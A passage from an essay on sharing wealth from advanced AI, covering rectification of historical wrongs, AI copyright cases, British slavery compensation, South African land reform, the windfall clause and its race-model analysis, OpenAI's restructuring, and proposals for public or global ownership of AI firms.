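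That argument is convincing when children would otherwise die of thirst, but less so when a company or government grabs land or data centres just before the transition, hoping the new economy will make how it got them seem outdated. Nobody would die if it had to return them, and lawmakers could announce in advance that they will require it to do so.

### Permanent wrongs and cheap redress

A promise to preserve everyone's share of wealth would make the effects of old wrongs much harder to undo. If people without wealth can no longer catch up by working, a family that enters the transition with nothing because of a theft in 1900 may still have nothing in 2300.

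Growth could also make these wrongs much easier to compensate. Suppose the 20 units were stolen a hundred years ago and the debt has grown at 3 percent interest a year. It is now 384 units, nearly four times the three owners' combined wealth, so nobody could pay it. If total wealth then grows to 100,000 units over 30 years while the interest keeps running, the debt reaches about 930 units, less than 1 percent of the total. If all the growth went to the first owner, she could pay the debt and still have more than 1,400 times her original 70 units.

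She would keep everything she owns today but give up some of her gain. This removes the most sympathetic objection to rectification, which is that innocent people would have to give up their homes and savings because of what their ancestors did. The three owners wouldn't have to agree on exactly what happened, because paying doubtful claims as well as strong ones would be cheap.

The calculation works only if the victims are owed a fixed sum plus ordinary interest. The third owner could argue that without the theft her family would have owned 20 of the 70 units that went into AI firms, and that those 20 would have grown to about 28,600. Nobody can know whether her family would have bought those shares or a house. This hardly matters before the transition, when the 20 units are worth about the same either way, but afterwards the size of the claim depends almost entirely on which they would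 have bought.

If land prices keep pace with total wealth, growth doesn't make it more affordable to buy back a valley. Money may also not compensate people who want that valley because their ancestors are buried there.

Abundance could revive claims that scarcity had superseded. Waldron says G has to share with F at least until F's members can move elsewhere. If the rain returns, F's members can go home. Similarly, a farmer's descendants may need disputed land now because they live off it, but they would need it much less if machines gave them a good income wherever they lived.

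The timing of compensation also matters. New Zealand settled with Ngāi Tahu in 1998 for NZ$170 million and an apology. The sum was tiny compared with the value of the land, but the tribe invested it, and its assets have since grown to more than NZ$1.5 billion. People who receive capital before a boom share in its gains, but the same sum paid afterwards may be worth almost nothing relative to everyone else's wealth.

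### Whether AI fortunes rest on a new wrong

Many writers and artists say that AI companies are committing a new injustice by training models on books, pictures and posts without asking the people who made them. If that is theft, then by Nozick's principles the fortunes built on it were unjustly acquired, and a rule that protects all existing holdings would protect them too.

The companies reply that a model learns from books much as people do, and that people don't owe a novelist a share of what they earn from skills they learned by reading her. The novelist also still has her novel, whereas the victim of a land grab no longer has the land. Writers answer that human readers don't produce millions of competing texts, and that a novel is worth less to its author if a machine can supply a passable imitation for free.

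American trial judges gave mixed answers in 2025 on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. In June, William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. He wrote, however, that training without permission would often be illegal, since models could flood the market with competing works. In an earlier case, a judge in Delaware had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied a rival's legal summaries to build its own search tool.

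American law therefore had no settled rule at the start of 2026. European law lets companies analyse published text unless the owner has opted out, but a Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

Even if the companies did wrong, what they owe is unclear. Suppose a thief takes $100 worth of timber and builds a boat worth $10,000. He might owe the owner the timber, its price or part of the boat. The Anthropic settlement resembles paying for the timber at well above the shop price. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which suggests it could have obtained many of the pirated ones legally for much less than $3,000 each. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion the month of the settlement, so the payment came to less than 1 percent of its value.

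Writers who claim a share of an AI company because it trained on their work have to show how much of its value came from that work. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion trained its models on 10 trillion words, and a tenth of its value comes from the text and the rest from chips, engineers and luck. An author of a million words would then be owed $10,000, and someone who had posted 10,000 words online would be owed $100. These sums are not negligible and would grow with the company, but they wouldn't give either writer a significant share of future wealth. The claim is strongest when made collectively, because the words came from a large part of humanity, including many people who are now dead. A collective claim supports a payment to everyone better than it supports royalties for a few.

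### Britain pays the slave owners

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and about 800,000 people became legally free in August 1834. The government paid their former owners £20 million, roughly 40 percent of its annual spending, and gave the freed people nothing. Most of those over six also had to work for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay for up to 45 hours a week, until public protest helped end the system in 1838.

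By Nozick's principles, Parliament paid the wrong people when it gave slave owners £20 million in compensation for abolition. Nobody can justly acquire another person by kidnapping her or her mother, so the owners had no entitlement for the state to buy out, and they owed the enslaved people for their labour. The £20 million came to £25 for each person freed, about what an English farm labourer earned in a year. If Parliament had paid the freed people instead, many could have bought land.

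The payment bought the cooperation of the owners, who had allies in both houses of Parliament and controlled the colonial assemblies. They had originally asked for more, and £20 million was less than half of the official valuation of the people they held. A serious argument for paying them is that a refusal might have delayed abolition, and a ten-year delay would have kept 800,000 people in slavery. The United States ended slavery through a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, and slave owners in the border states had turned down Abraham Lincoln's offer of compensation in 1862.

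This argument supports paying the owners, but it doesn't justify leaving out everyone else. The owners were paid because they could block the law, and the range of deals two parties will accept depends on what each can do to the other. The enslaved people had some power too. As many as 60,000 joined a rising in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last, and the authorities killed or executed more than 500. But the enslaved had no seats in Parliament, and nobody negotiated with them.

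British taxpayers paid the £20 million, much of it through taxes on ordinary goods, and the Treasury redeemed the last of the debt only in 2015. The apprentices also bore part of the burden, through four years of forced labour. The peace was incomplete. The planters kept the best land in Jamaica, and in 1865 poverty and land disputes led to the Morant Bay rebellion, which troops suppressed, killing more than 400 people.

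### South Africa protects title and promises land

South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 confined black ownership to about 7 percent of the country, which a later law raised to about 13 percent. The constitution of 1996 protects existing property, including land that white owners held because of these laws. It also entitles people who lost land through racial laws after June 1913 to get it back or receive other redress, and it requires the state to widen access to land. If the state expropriates land, compensation must be "just and equitable", taking into account factors that include market value and how the owner acquired the land.

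The government planned to transfer 30 percent of white-owned farmland, about 25 million hectares, within five years. It missed that deadline and several later ones. By 2018 its programmes had transferred about 8.4 million hectares, roughly a tenth of the farmland. Some agricultural economists estimate that the share is closer to a quarter when they include land that black buyers bought privately and claims that the state settled in cash.

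South Africa's Gini coefficient for income rose from about 0.59 in 1993 to 0.63 in 2014. By one estimate, the richest tenth of South Africans owned about 86 percent of all wealth in 2017, and their share had not clearly declined since apartheid. Land reform alone could not have changed these figures much, because farming is a small part of the economy and most wealth now consists of pensions, shares and houses.

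South Africa's settlement brought peace between the state and the white minority, which still controlled the army and most of the economy in 1994. About 14,000 people had died in political violence during four years of negotiations, and many observers had expected a civil war. The burden of the settlement fell mostly on landless black South Africans, who got the vote at once but were told to wait for land and other redress.

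A panel led by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe found in 2017 that corruption, weak administration and a lack of political will had held back land reform more than the cost of compensation, so the protection of property was not the main reason for the delay. For years land reform received less than 1 percent of the national budget. Maseko (2026), in *The economics of the land question*, adds that land is of little use without registered title, water and money. By his figures, about 17 million people live on communal land that they can't sell or borrow against. A new farmer needs R40,000 to R60,000 per hectare before planting anything, and a water licence can take two years.

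South African President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a new Expropriation Act in January 2025. It lets the state take land without paying in some cases, such as when the owner has abandoned it or holds it unused hoping its price will rise. The lobby group AfriForum argued in court that the constitution has no category of expropriation without compensation (George Herald, *Expropriation Act case*, 2026). The Democratic Alliance joined the challenge although it belongs to the governing coalition (Hawker, *Unpacked*, 2026). The president's lawyers replied that the constitution already lets judges decide what compensation is just and equitable, and that the amount can sometimes be zero (Briefly News, *Expropriation Act is constitutionally sound*). The Western Cape High Court heard the case in August 2026.

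Another South African court rejected something close to supersession. People had lived unlawfully on a private site in Tshwane for so long that they had homes, livelihoods and a community there. The city tried to expropriate the land instead of carrying out an order to move them. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled against the city, according to Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* (2026). The court held that long unlawful occupation does not end ownership, and that the duty to house the occupiers falls mainly on the state rather than the landowner. Waldron might answer that the ruling is workable only while the state has somewhere else to house them.

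The 1996 bargain secured owners' existing rights more firmly than it secured land for the landless. An owner could go to court the next day to defend her farm, while most landless people depended on future governments to fund redistribution and on future officials to carry it out. Tembeka Ngcukaitobi, a South African advocate, said in 2025 that the country should have passed a law to redistribute land equitably when it adopted the constitution (The Citizen's *High Court showdown* (2026)). The majority had its best chance to insist on a schedule for redistribution then, because owners still needed its agreement to keep their titles.

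## The windfall clause

Supporters of a windfall clause would ask AI companies for a binding promise now to share any enormous new wealth, before anyone knows which of them will get it. Existing fortunes and ordinary profits would stay with their owners. By acting early, supporters want to avoid the kind of delay that held up South African land reform.

EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked it out in detail at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signed would have to give away part of its profits if it ever earned a windfall, meaning profits equal to a noticeable fraction of world output. They suggest 1 percent as a rough threshold. They think a windfall is unlikely but possible, and say they aren't very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

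### What a company would owe

Any plan to share only new wealth needs a baseline, a date or amount that separates protected old wealth from new wealth that can be shared. O'Keefe and colleagues use an amount. They measure a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a fraction of world output, because a sum that would be huge today might be modest in a much larger economy. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

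| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Fraction of that part it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and a company's profit is 2 percent of that, or $2 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1 percent of the next $900 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $1 trillion. That comes to $209 billion, or 10.45 percent of its profit. A company earning 1 percent of world output would owe 0.9 percent of its profit, and one earning 20 percent would owe about 34 percent. Because the company keeps at least half of every extra dollar, it never gains by holding its profits down.

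O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause to leave ordinary profits almost untouched. The lowest paying bracket takes 1 percent of profits above 0.1 percent of world output, a rate close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had profits above that threshold, and Apple's were about 0.06 percent of world output. In its 2024 financial year, Apple earned about $123 billion before tax, roughly 0.11 percent, and would have owed a little over $100 million. It made most of that money by selling phones, so the bracket already covers profits that have little to do with advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want small early payments anyway, because a company that has made them will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

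The clause addresses the concentration of profits in one company, which is a different problem from a high capital share. If 50 companies each earned profits equal to 0.9 percent of world output, they would together earn 45 percent of world output but owe only 0.4 percent of it. A single company earning the same 45 percent would owe about 19 percent of world output, though workers could lose their wages in either case.

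### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want the recipient to spend money effectively, be safe from corruption, have public support, and be acceptable to the companies that sign. They sketch three possible recipients. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for every living person in equal shares. An AI for Good Fund would pay for uses of AI that serve agreed international goals, such as ending hunger.

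If a Windfall Trust divided the $209 billion equally, each person would get about $25 a year, which wouldn't replace anyone's wages. But the payments would grow with the economy. If world output were a hundred times larger, a company earning 2 percent of it would owe about $2,500 per person a year, which could lift the poorest people well above their present incomes. The clause could help provide an income floor, but only after enormous growth or if a few companies earned much more than 2 percent.

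### Whether directors may sign

The clause would be a contract between the company and the recipient. Under American law, a promise to make a gift usually isn't enforceable unless the other side gives something in return, so the recipient might agree to set up programmes and publicise the company's support. Courts also enforce some charitable pledges that people have relied on. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the standard example of a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. If the university has continued its fundraising campaign, it can collect the rest from his estate.

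A harder question is whether directors, who must act in the company's interests, may promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Judges there give directors wide discretion over donations but expect gifts to be reasonable, and treat the tax code's limit of 10 percent of a company's taxable income as a helpful guide. In the only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, the court approved a settlement that included a gift worth 15 to 17 percent of the company's income, by one side's valuation. But a company with very large profits would owe a much larger share of its income under the clause.

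O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a windfall clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs it, as it would judge a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the whole company at only $100 million earlier that year. The options were worth far less when Facebook granted them, even though the pay looks absurd in hindsight. Shareholders who objected to a windfall clause would have about three years from the signing to sue, and later payments under the contract wouldn't give them more time.

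To show how low the expected cost could be, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year and get an expected cost of $649 million. They do this by multiplying by 0.9 for each year; the more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. They compare their figure, which covers all future payments, with the $447 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in that year alone. In return, the company might gain goodwill from customers, recruit researchers more easily, and face less risk that a government would seize its assets.

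Signing is cheap only while a windfall is remote. If the company had a 10 percent chance of making the same profits, starting in nine years, the promise would cost it about $230 billion by the usual method. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, therefore recommends that the clause take effect before any company has a serious prospect of such profits. The 2020 report warns that companies will become less willing to sign as that prospect becomes clearer.

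### Whether the clause would slow a race

In an earlier example, two AI firms competed for a prize of 100, and guaranteeing each of them 45 removed the incentive to rush. A windfall clause might have a similar effect, even though the money goes to good causes instead of the losing firm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this by adding the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

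In the model, each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1, and a losing firm still gets something, with the amount depending on how strongly it dislikes its rival's victory.

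Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, and each firm considers the other's victory half as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the rival can win only by choosing less than 0.2. The high risk of disaster would then make winning worth less than 0.2 to the rival, while losing is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the rival has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, the rival would gain by overtaking, so the leader stays at 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the firms' dislike of losing to each other, up to a maximum of 1.

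Now suppose both firms have pledged two thirds of the prize to causes they both like fairly well. They consider the whole prize going to those causes only a quarter as bad as a disaster. Losing is then less unpleasant, because most of the prize goes to those causes whoever wins. The leader can now choose full safety without tempting the rival to overtake.

| | No clause | Two thirds pledged |
|---|---|---|
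| Chance of disaster | 60% | 0% |
| Value to the leader | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Value to the rival | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The leader gives up most of the prize and is still better off, because without the clause it would probably have got nothing.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would join before they knew who was ahead. In their standard example, two firms are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2, and the average risk of disaster is 23 percent. Firms would pledge the entire prize to remove this risk, as long as they considered the donations no more than about 0.4 times as bad as a disaster. With five firms, the model's formulas give a risk of 45 percent and a limit of 0.67. Firms would then join even if they would rather see a rival win than see the prize donated. Firms therefore have the most reason to join when the risk of disaster is highest.

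These results depend on much larger pledges than O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. If the two firms in the first example pledged 10.45 percent of the prize, which is what a company earning 2 percent of world output would owe, the risk of disaster would fall only from 60 percent to 56.5 percent. A pledge small enough for companies to accept may therefore do little to slow them down.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the contract takes effect only if every competitor signs, so any one firm can block it. They assume that a disaster would hurt all the firms equally, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking such a disaster.

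They argue that the promise is credible because firms rarely want to leave the agreement once they learn who is ahead. I think this is too optimistic, even for their standard example. With their distribution of capabilities, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead in 56 percent of races. A leader that far ahead would choose full safety even without the clause, so it gains nothing from the agreement and would rather keep the money. The model also assumes that the winner pays. But once the race is over and the danger has passed, every winner has a commitment problem, because keeping its promise no longer makes it any safer.

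### Whether the clause touches only new wealth

A company that promises part of a future windfall is giving up something its shareholders already own, even before it earns the money, because the price they pay for their shares includes the chance of future profits.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion. Its ordinary business accounts for $400 billion, and the other $600 billion reflects a 2 percent chance of $30,000 billion in profits. If the company signs a clause that gives away half of any windfall, that chance is worth $300 billion to shareholders. The company's value falls to $700 billion on the day it signs, even though nobody has earned a windfall and the clause may never apply. Shareholders already own the chance of a windfall as part of their shares, which they can sell, borrow against or retire on.

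Taking 10.45 percent of the windfall instead of half would lower the company's value by about $63 billion. The loss depends on the rate and on how likely investors think a windfall is. If investors had given a windfall a 0.01 percent chance, it would have contributed only $3 billion to the price, and even the clause that takes half would have removed $1.5 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues had such a small chance in mind.

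If a windfall arrives, shareholders get $15,000 billion even with the clause, 15 times what the company was worth before it signed. If no windfall arrives, the company is worth $400 billion with or without the clause, so the clause takes nothing from shareholders in that case. But it lowers the value of the shares beforehand, which matters to a shareholder who needs to sell before anyone knows the outcome.

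The loss falls on the founders, employees and investors who held shares when the market learned of the promise. Someone who buys 1 percent of the company after it has signed the clause pays $7 billion instead of $10 billion, so she has no complaint if the company later gives half the windfall away. If the founders signed on the company's first day, when its shares were worth almost nothing, they would give up a chance at future wealth, but nobody would lose an existing fortune.

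If a company signs the clause after people have invested, the loss can fall on them more or less arbitrarily. A pension fund that bought 1 percent of the company for $10 billion the day before it signed would lose $3 billion overnight. The early investor who sold the fund those shares would lose nothing, though he may have held them for years and made a large profit. The fund could fairly say that it bought on different terms. The company could answer that shareholders know directors may make donations, but that is a weak answer when the donation costs 30 percent of the company's value.

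A loss of that size also weakens the legal argument. O'Keefe and colleagues think directors may legally sign because a windfall is unlikely, which keeps the expected cost low, but a judge might not call a gift worth $300 billion reasonable. The claim that the clause affects only new wealth also depends on a windfall being unlikely. As a windfall becomes more likely, the share price already reflects more of it, and directors have less freedom to promise it away.

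If the promise costs shareholders very little in expectation because a windfall is unlikely, recipients can't expect much money from it either. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich shareholder, and that society should care more about the distant future than investors do. They add that the clause could reassure people even if no company ever earned a windfall.

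A company that signs alone will also find it harder to raise money. If the company in the example needs $100 billion from new investors, it has to give them about 9 percent of its shares without the clause and 12.5 percent with it. Investors might prefer a competitor that hasn't signed, and the less public-spirited company would then be more likely to win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the donation in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the windfall. This protects the new investors by leaving less for the recipients and the older shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

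### How a company could avoid paying

A company could try to move its profits into a subsidiary that hadn't signed, as some companies do to avoid tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group. Emptying the company's accounts by paying dividends first would probably be illegal, because a company may pay dividends only out of what is left after its debts. The company could also avoid declaring a large profit by spending its income on unnecessary buildings and equipment. O'Keefe and colleagues consider tying payments to the company's stock market value instead, which is harder for managers to push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in years when it made no profit.

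Selling the technology to a company that hasn't signed is a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit. If the AI were worth $30 trillion, a fair price would trigger the clause just as the company's own earnings would. This works if the sale happens after the windfall has become certain. But the company could sell early, for $600 billion, while investors still see a 2 percent chance of success. With world output at $100 trillion, a $600 billion profit is well below the 1 percent threshold. Under the illustrative brackets, the company would owe $5 billion, and the buyer would owe nothing even if it later earned the windfall.

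The recipient might sue over such a sale, but *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, argues that English courts would probably give it little help. A court usually awards damages for the injured party's losses, but not for those that depend on "remote speculation". A judge in the year before a windfall may find it absurd that one company is about to earn more than 1 percent of world output. If she thinks a $209 billion payment has a 1 percent chance of coming due, the damages come to about $2 billion, and the company profits by breaking its promise. She could instead order the company to keep its promise, but not if this would force it to break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith.

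The post suggests letting a panel of experts estimate the chance of a windfall, although companies would want sceptics on the panel. It also suggests that companies promise a special class of shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something the other side can't buy elsewhere. This would help most if the company issued the shares early. The problem is also smaller once a company has publicly declared a windfall, because the court can then determine the debt from its accounts.

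Jan Leike, a researcher who works on making AI systems follow human intentions, doubts that any contract written today could survive the search for loopholes. In *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*, a 2020 critique, he imagines a company with $11 trillion in annual profits. He says it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers in a single year, a million times a generous $10 million budget for drafting the clause. Two activists whom McDonald's sued for libel in 1990 lost a case in which they spent about £30,000 and the company spent several million, a ratio below 1,000 to 1.

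Leike says he made his numbers up, and they are too high under the illustrative brackets. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $11 trillion would owe about $2.3 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. Even that is 230,000 times the drafting budget. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because past some point the result depends on the evidence and the judge. That is probably true in an ordinary court, but a company could also spend the money on changing the law.

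The company might become too powerful for anyone to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it could bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a good record of enforcement and giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would help it in court. These measures depend on the company's cooperation or on a state strong enough to compel it. Shareholders would face the same danger, because a company that could ignore a court order to pay a charity could also ignore an order to pay dividends.

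Some critics object to the clause even if companies honour it, because private organisations would decide how to spend sums as large as a government's budget. O'Keefe and colleagues would let people elect some of the managers or challenge them in court. They think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause if governments ever agree on one. They acknowledge that the clause shares the profits of advanced AI but leaves control over it in private hands.

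Who chooses the causes also affects the race. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the clause makes firms more careful because the donated part of the prize is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so winning matters less. If the winner's chief executive could choose causes that only she cared about, the donation would be worth much more to her than to the loser, and firms would have at least as much reason to race as before.

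### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned the rest to the non-profit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this cap as a possible form for a windfall clause. The cap avoided the unfairness to the pension fund because investors knew about it before they invested.

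OpenAI completed the restructuring it had announced in December 2024 on 28 October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, this removed the capped-profit model. No investor had yet reached the cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation holds conventional shares, and all shareholders benefit proportionally from any increase in the company's value.

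In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities* puts the stake at 26 percent of the company, with a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a milestone. Microsoft received 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

The Foundation gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for a share of more ordinary success. The table compares a 26 percent stake, ignoring any extra shares, with the capped arrangement, assuming the caps had allowed investors to receive a total of $1,000 billion before the non-profit got anything.

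| Total value of the company | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1,350 billion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $9,000 billion | $2,600 billion |
| $30,000 billion | $29,000 billion | $7,800 billion |

The Foundation is better off with its shares than under the old terms if OpenAI becomes a very large company but no more than that, and it can use the shares long before any windfall. But if OpenAI earns profits on the scale that a windfall clause is meant for, investors will keep trillions of dollars that the old terms would have given to the non-profit.

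Investors wanted the change. According to eWeek, SoftBank could have cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted. This fits the share-price example, since limits on distant profits can make investors less willing to pay today. But SoftBank's condition covered the restructuring as a whole, so it doesn't show how much removing the cap alone was worth.

All of humanity, the non-profit's stated beneficiary, had no vote on the deal. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object on the public's behalf, but they let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and governance. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued to return it to its former non-profit structure and asked for $150 billion, which he promised to give to charity. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that a jury found he had sued too late.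 O'Keefe and colleagues count on time limits on lawsuits to protect a windfall clause from unhappy shareholders, but these limits can also defeat someone trying to enforce a promise.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also contained a term that depended on success. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was to end once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most valuable work. The 2025 deal extended Microsoft's access through 2032, including access to such systems. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the term's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

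A windfall clause would be somewhat harder to undo than the profit cap. OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company that owed it the money, whereas an independent recipient could refuse to release a company from its contract. But the recipient might accept $130 billion today in place of a small chance of trillions, which could be a sensible trade for a charity with urgent uses for the money. To prevent this, the contract would have to bar the recipient from selling its claim.

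No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause as of October 2026. The best time to sign may already have passed for the leading developers, because investors now pay heavily for the chance of enormous profits. A new company could still sign before raising any money. Google made a similar commitment on a small scale before its initial public offering in 2004, when it told investors it would give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to charitable work. O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year.

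## Taxes, public stakes and other ways to share new wealth

A windfall clause works only if companies agree to it. Other proposals for sharing the new wealth would help more people buy shares in AI companies, have governments acquire the shares, or tax spending, land, inheritances or capital. These proposals differ most in what existing owners would keep.

### Buying into AI companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes the method that requires the least from existing owners. Companies trying to build AGI would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including those of rival countries. In his most detailed example, a single American company leads the field. Anyone may buy its ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible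 AI, and no country may hold more than perhaps 20 percent.

The American government would still regulate and tax the company, but it would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could also put data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize them all. It could give foreign governments cryptographic keys and build the data centres to shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending signed messages.

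Bostrom thinks this is feasible because it relies on law that already works. Courts, stock exchanges and investors know how to deal with a company that has foreign shareholders, whereas a new international body might take years to set up. Ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend the company. For the same reason, multinational firms that build expensive plants in countries with weak courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors. A rival state that owned part of the company would have somewhat less reason to race against it, though he accepts that this wouldn't be enough today to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

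The plan therefore needs property law to withstand more strain than it ever has. People who own 5 percent of a company may defend it against seizure, but those who control the army could gain more by seizing the other 95 percent. Bostrom offers the plan for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that by the end of that period people will have a clearer idea of what should replace it.

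People without savings can't buy shares, so they would get nothing. Bostrom replies that a realistic alternative could be more unequal. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 95.8 percent of the world's people would own none of it, and the Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for existing share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This comparison makes his plan look more equal than it would be, because it assumes that people would own AI shares in the same proportions as shares in general, but founders, employees and early investors own much of the private developers. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

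Anyone who buys shares at the market price also pays for the growth the market already expects, so wide share ownership spreads only the gains that nobody foresaw. Founders and early investors keep the value of the expected growth. The government's promise not to seize property would also make existing shareholders richer. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion if its property is safe, and investors see a 10 percent chance that the state will seize everything. Its shares are then worth about $900 billion. A believable promise would immediately add about $100 billion, so the government could reasonably ask shareholders for something in return.

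Some people who think the developers have put everyone in danger object to protecting the founders' fortunes. Bostrom replied in an online discussion of the paper that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who invested under existing rules. He would still allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as rates stayed well below 100 percent.

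Poor countries could buy shares as well. In a 2026 podcast, Patel asked Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, what a country such as Nigeria should do if it makes neither AI models nor chips. Trammell would prioritize investing abroad, either through a national fund or by subsidizing citizens who buy shares. If Nigeria invested $1 billion and the stake grew a thousandfold, it would have about $4,300 for each of its roughly 230 million people.

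It is hard to know which shares to buy. Imas contrasts electricity, where users got most of the benefit, with social media, where the platforms kept the profits. A fund that holds every listed company will capture the growth if AI resembles electricity, but if AI resembles social media, a few firms may capture it, and Nigeria may not own shares in them. Trammell is fairly optimistic because listed companies still account for most American corporate wealth, and he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long.

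### Public funds and state stakes

A government can own shares on behalf of people who have no savings. The cost to existing shareholders depends on how the government acquires the shares. The table starts with a company worth $1,000 billion.

| How the state gets its stake | What the state pays | What existing shareholders have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 10% from shareholders at the market price | $100 billion | $900 billion in shares and $100 billion in cash |
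| Buys newly issued shares worth 10% of the enlarged company | $111 billion | $1,000 billion in shares |
| Receives 5% as a gift from the company | Nothing | $950 billion in shares |
| Requires the company to hand over 50% | Nothing | $500 billion in shares |

When the company issues new shares for free, someone who owned 1,000 shares still owns 1,000, but each is a claim on a smaller fraction of the company. Economists call this dilution.

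In August 2025, the American government bought newly issued shares in the chipmaker Intel, taking a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, a total discount of nearly $1.9 billion. The money came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel, so existing shareholders gave up almost a tenth of the company for money they had expected it to receive anyway.

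Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June 2026. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes his bill as a 50 percent levy on AI companies, paid in shares. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* adds that the government would get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. The resulting fund could pay yearly dividends and support health care, education and housing, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. Cameron's critical post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) puts the fund at $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each would receive about $800 annually.

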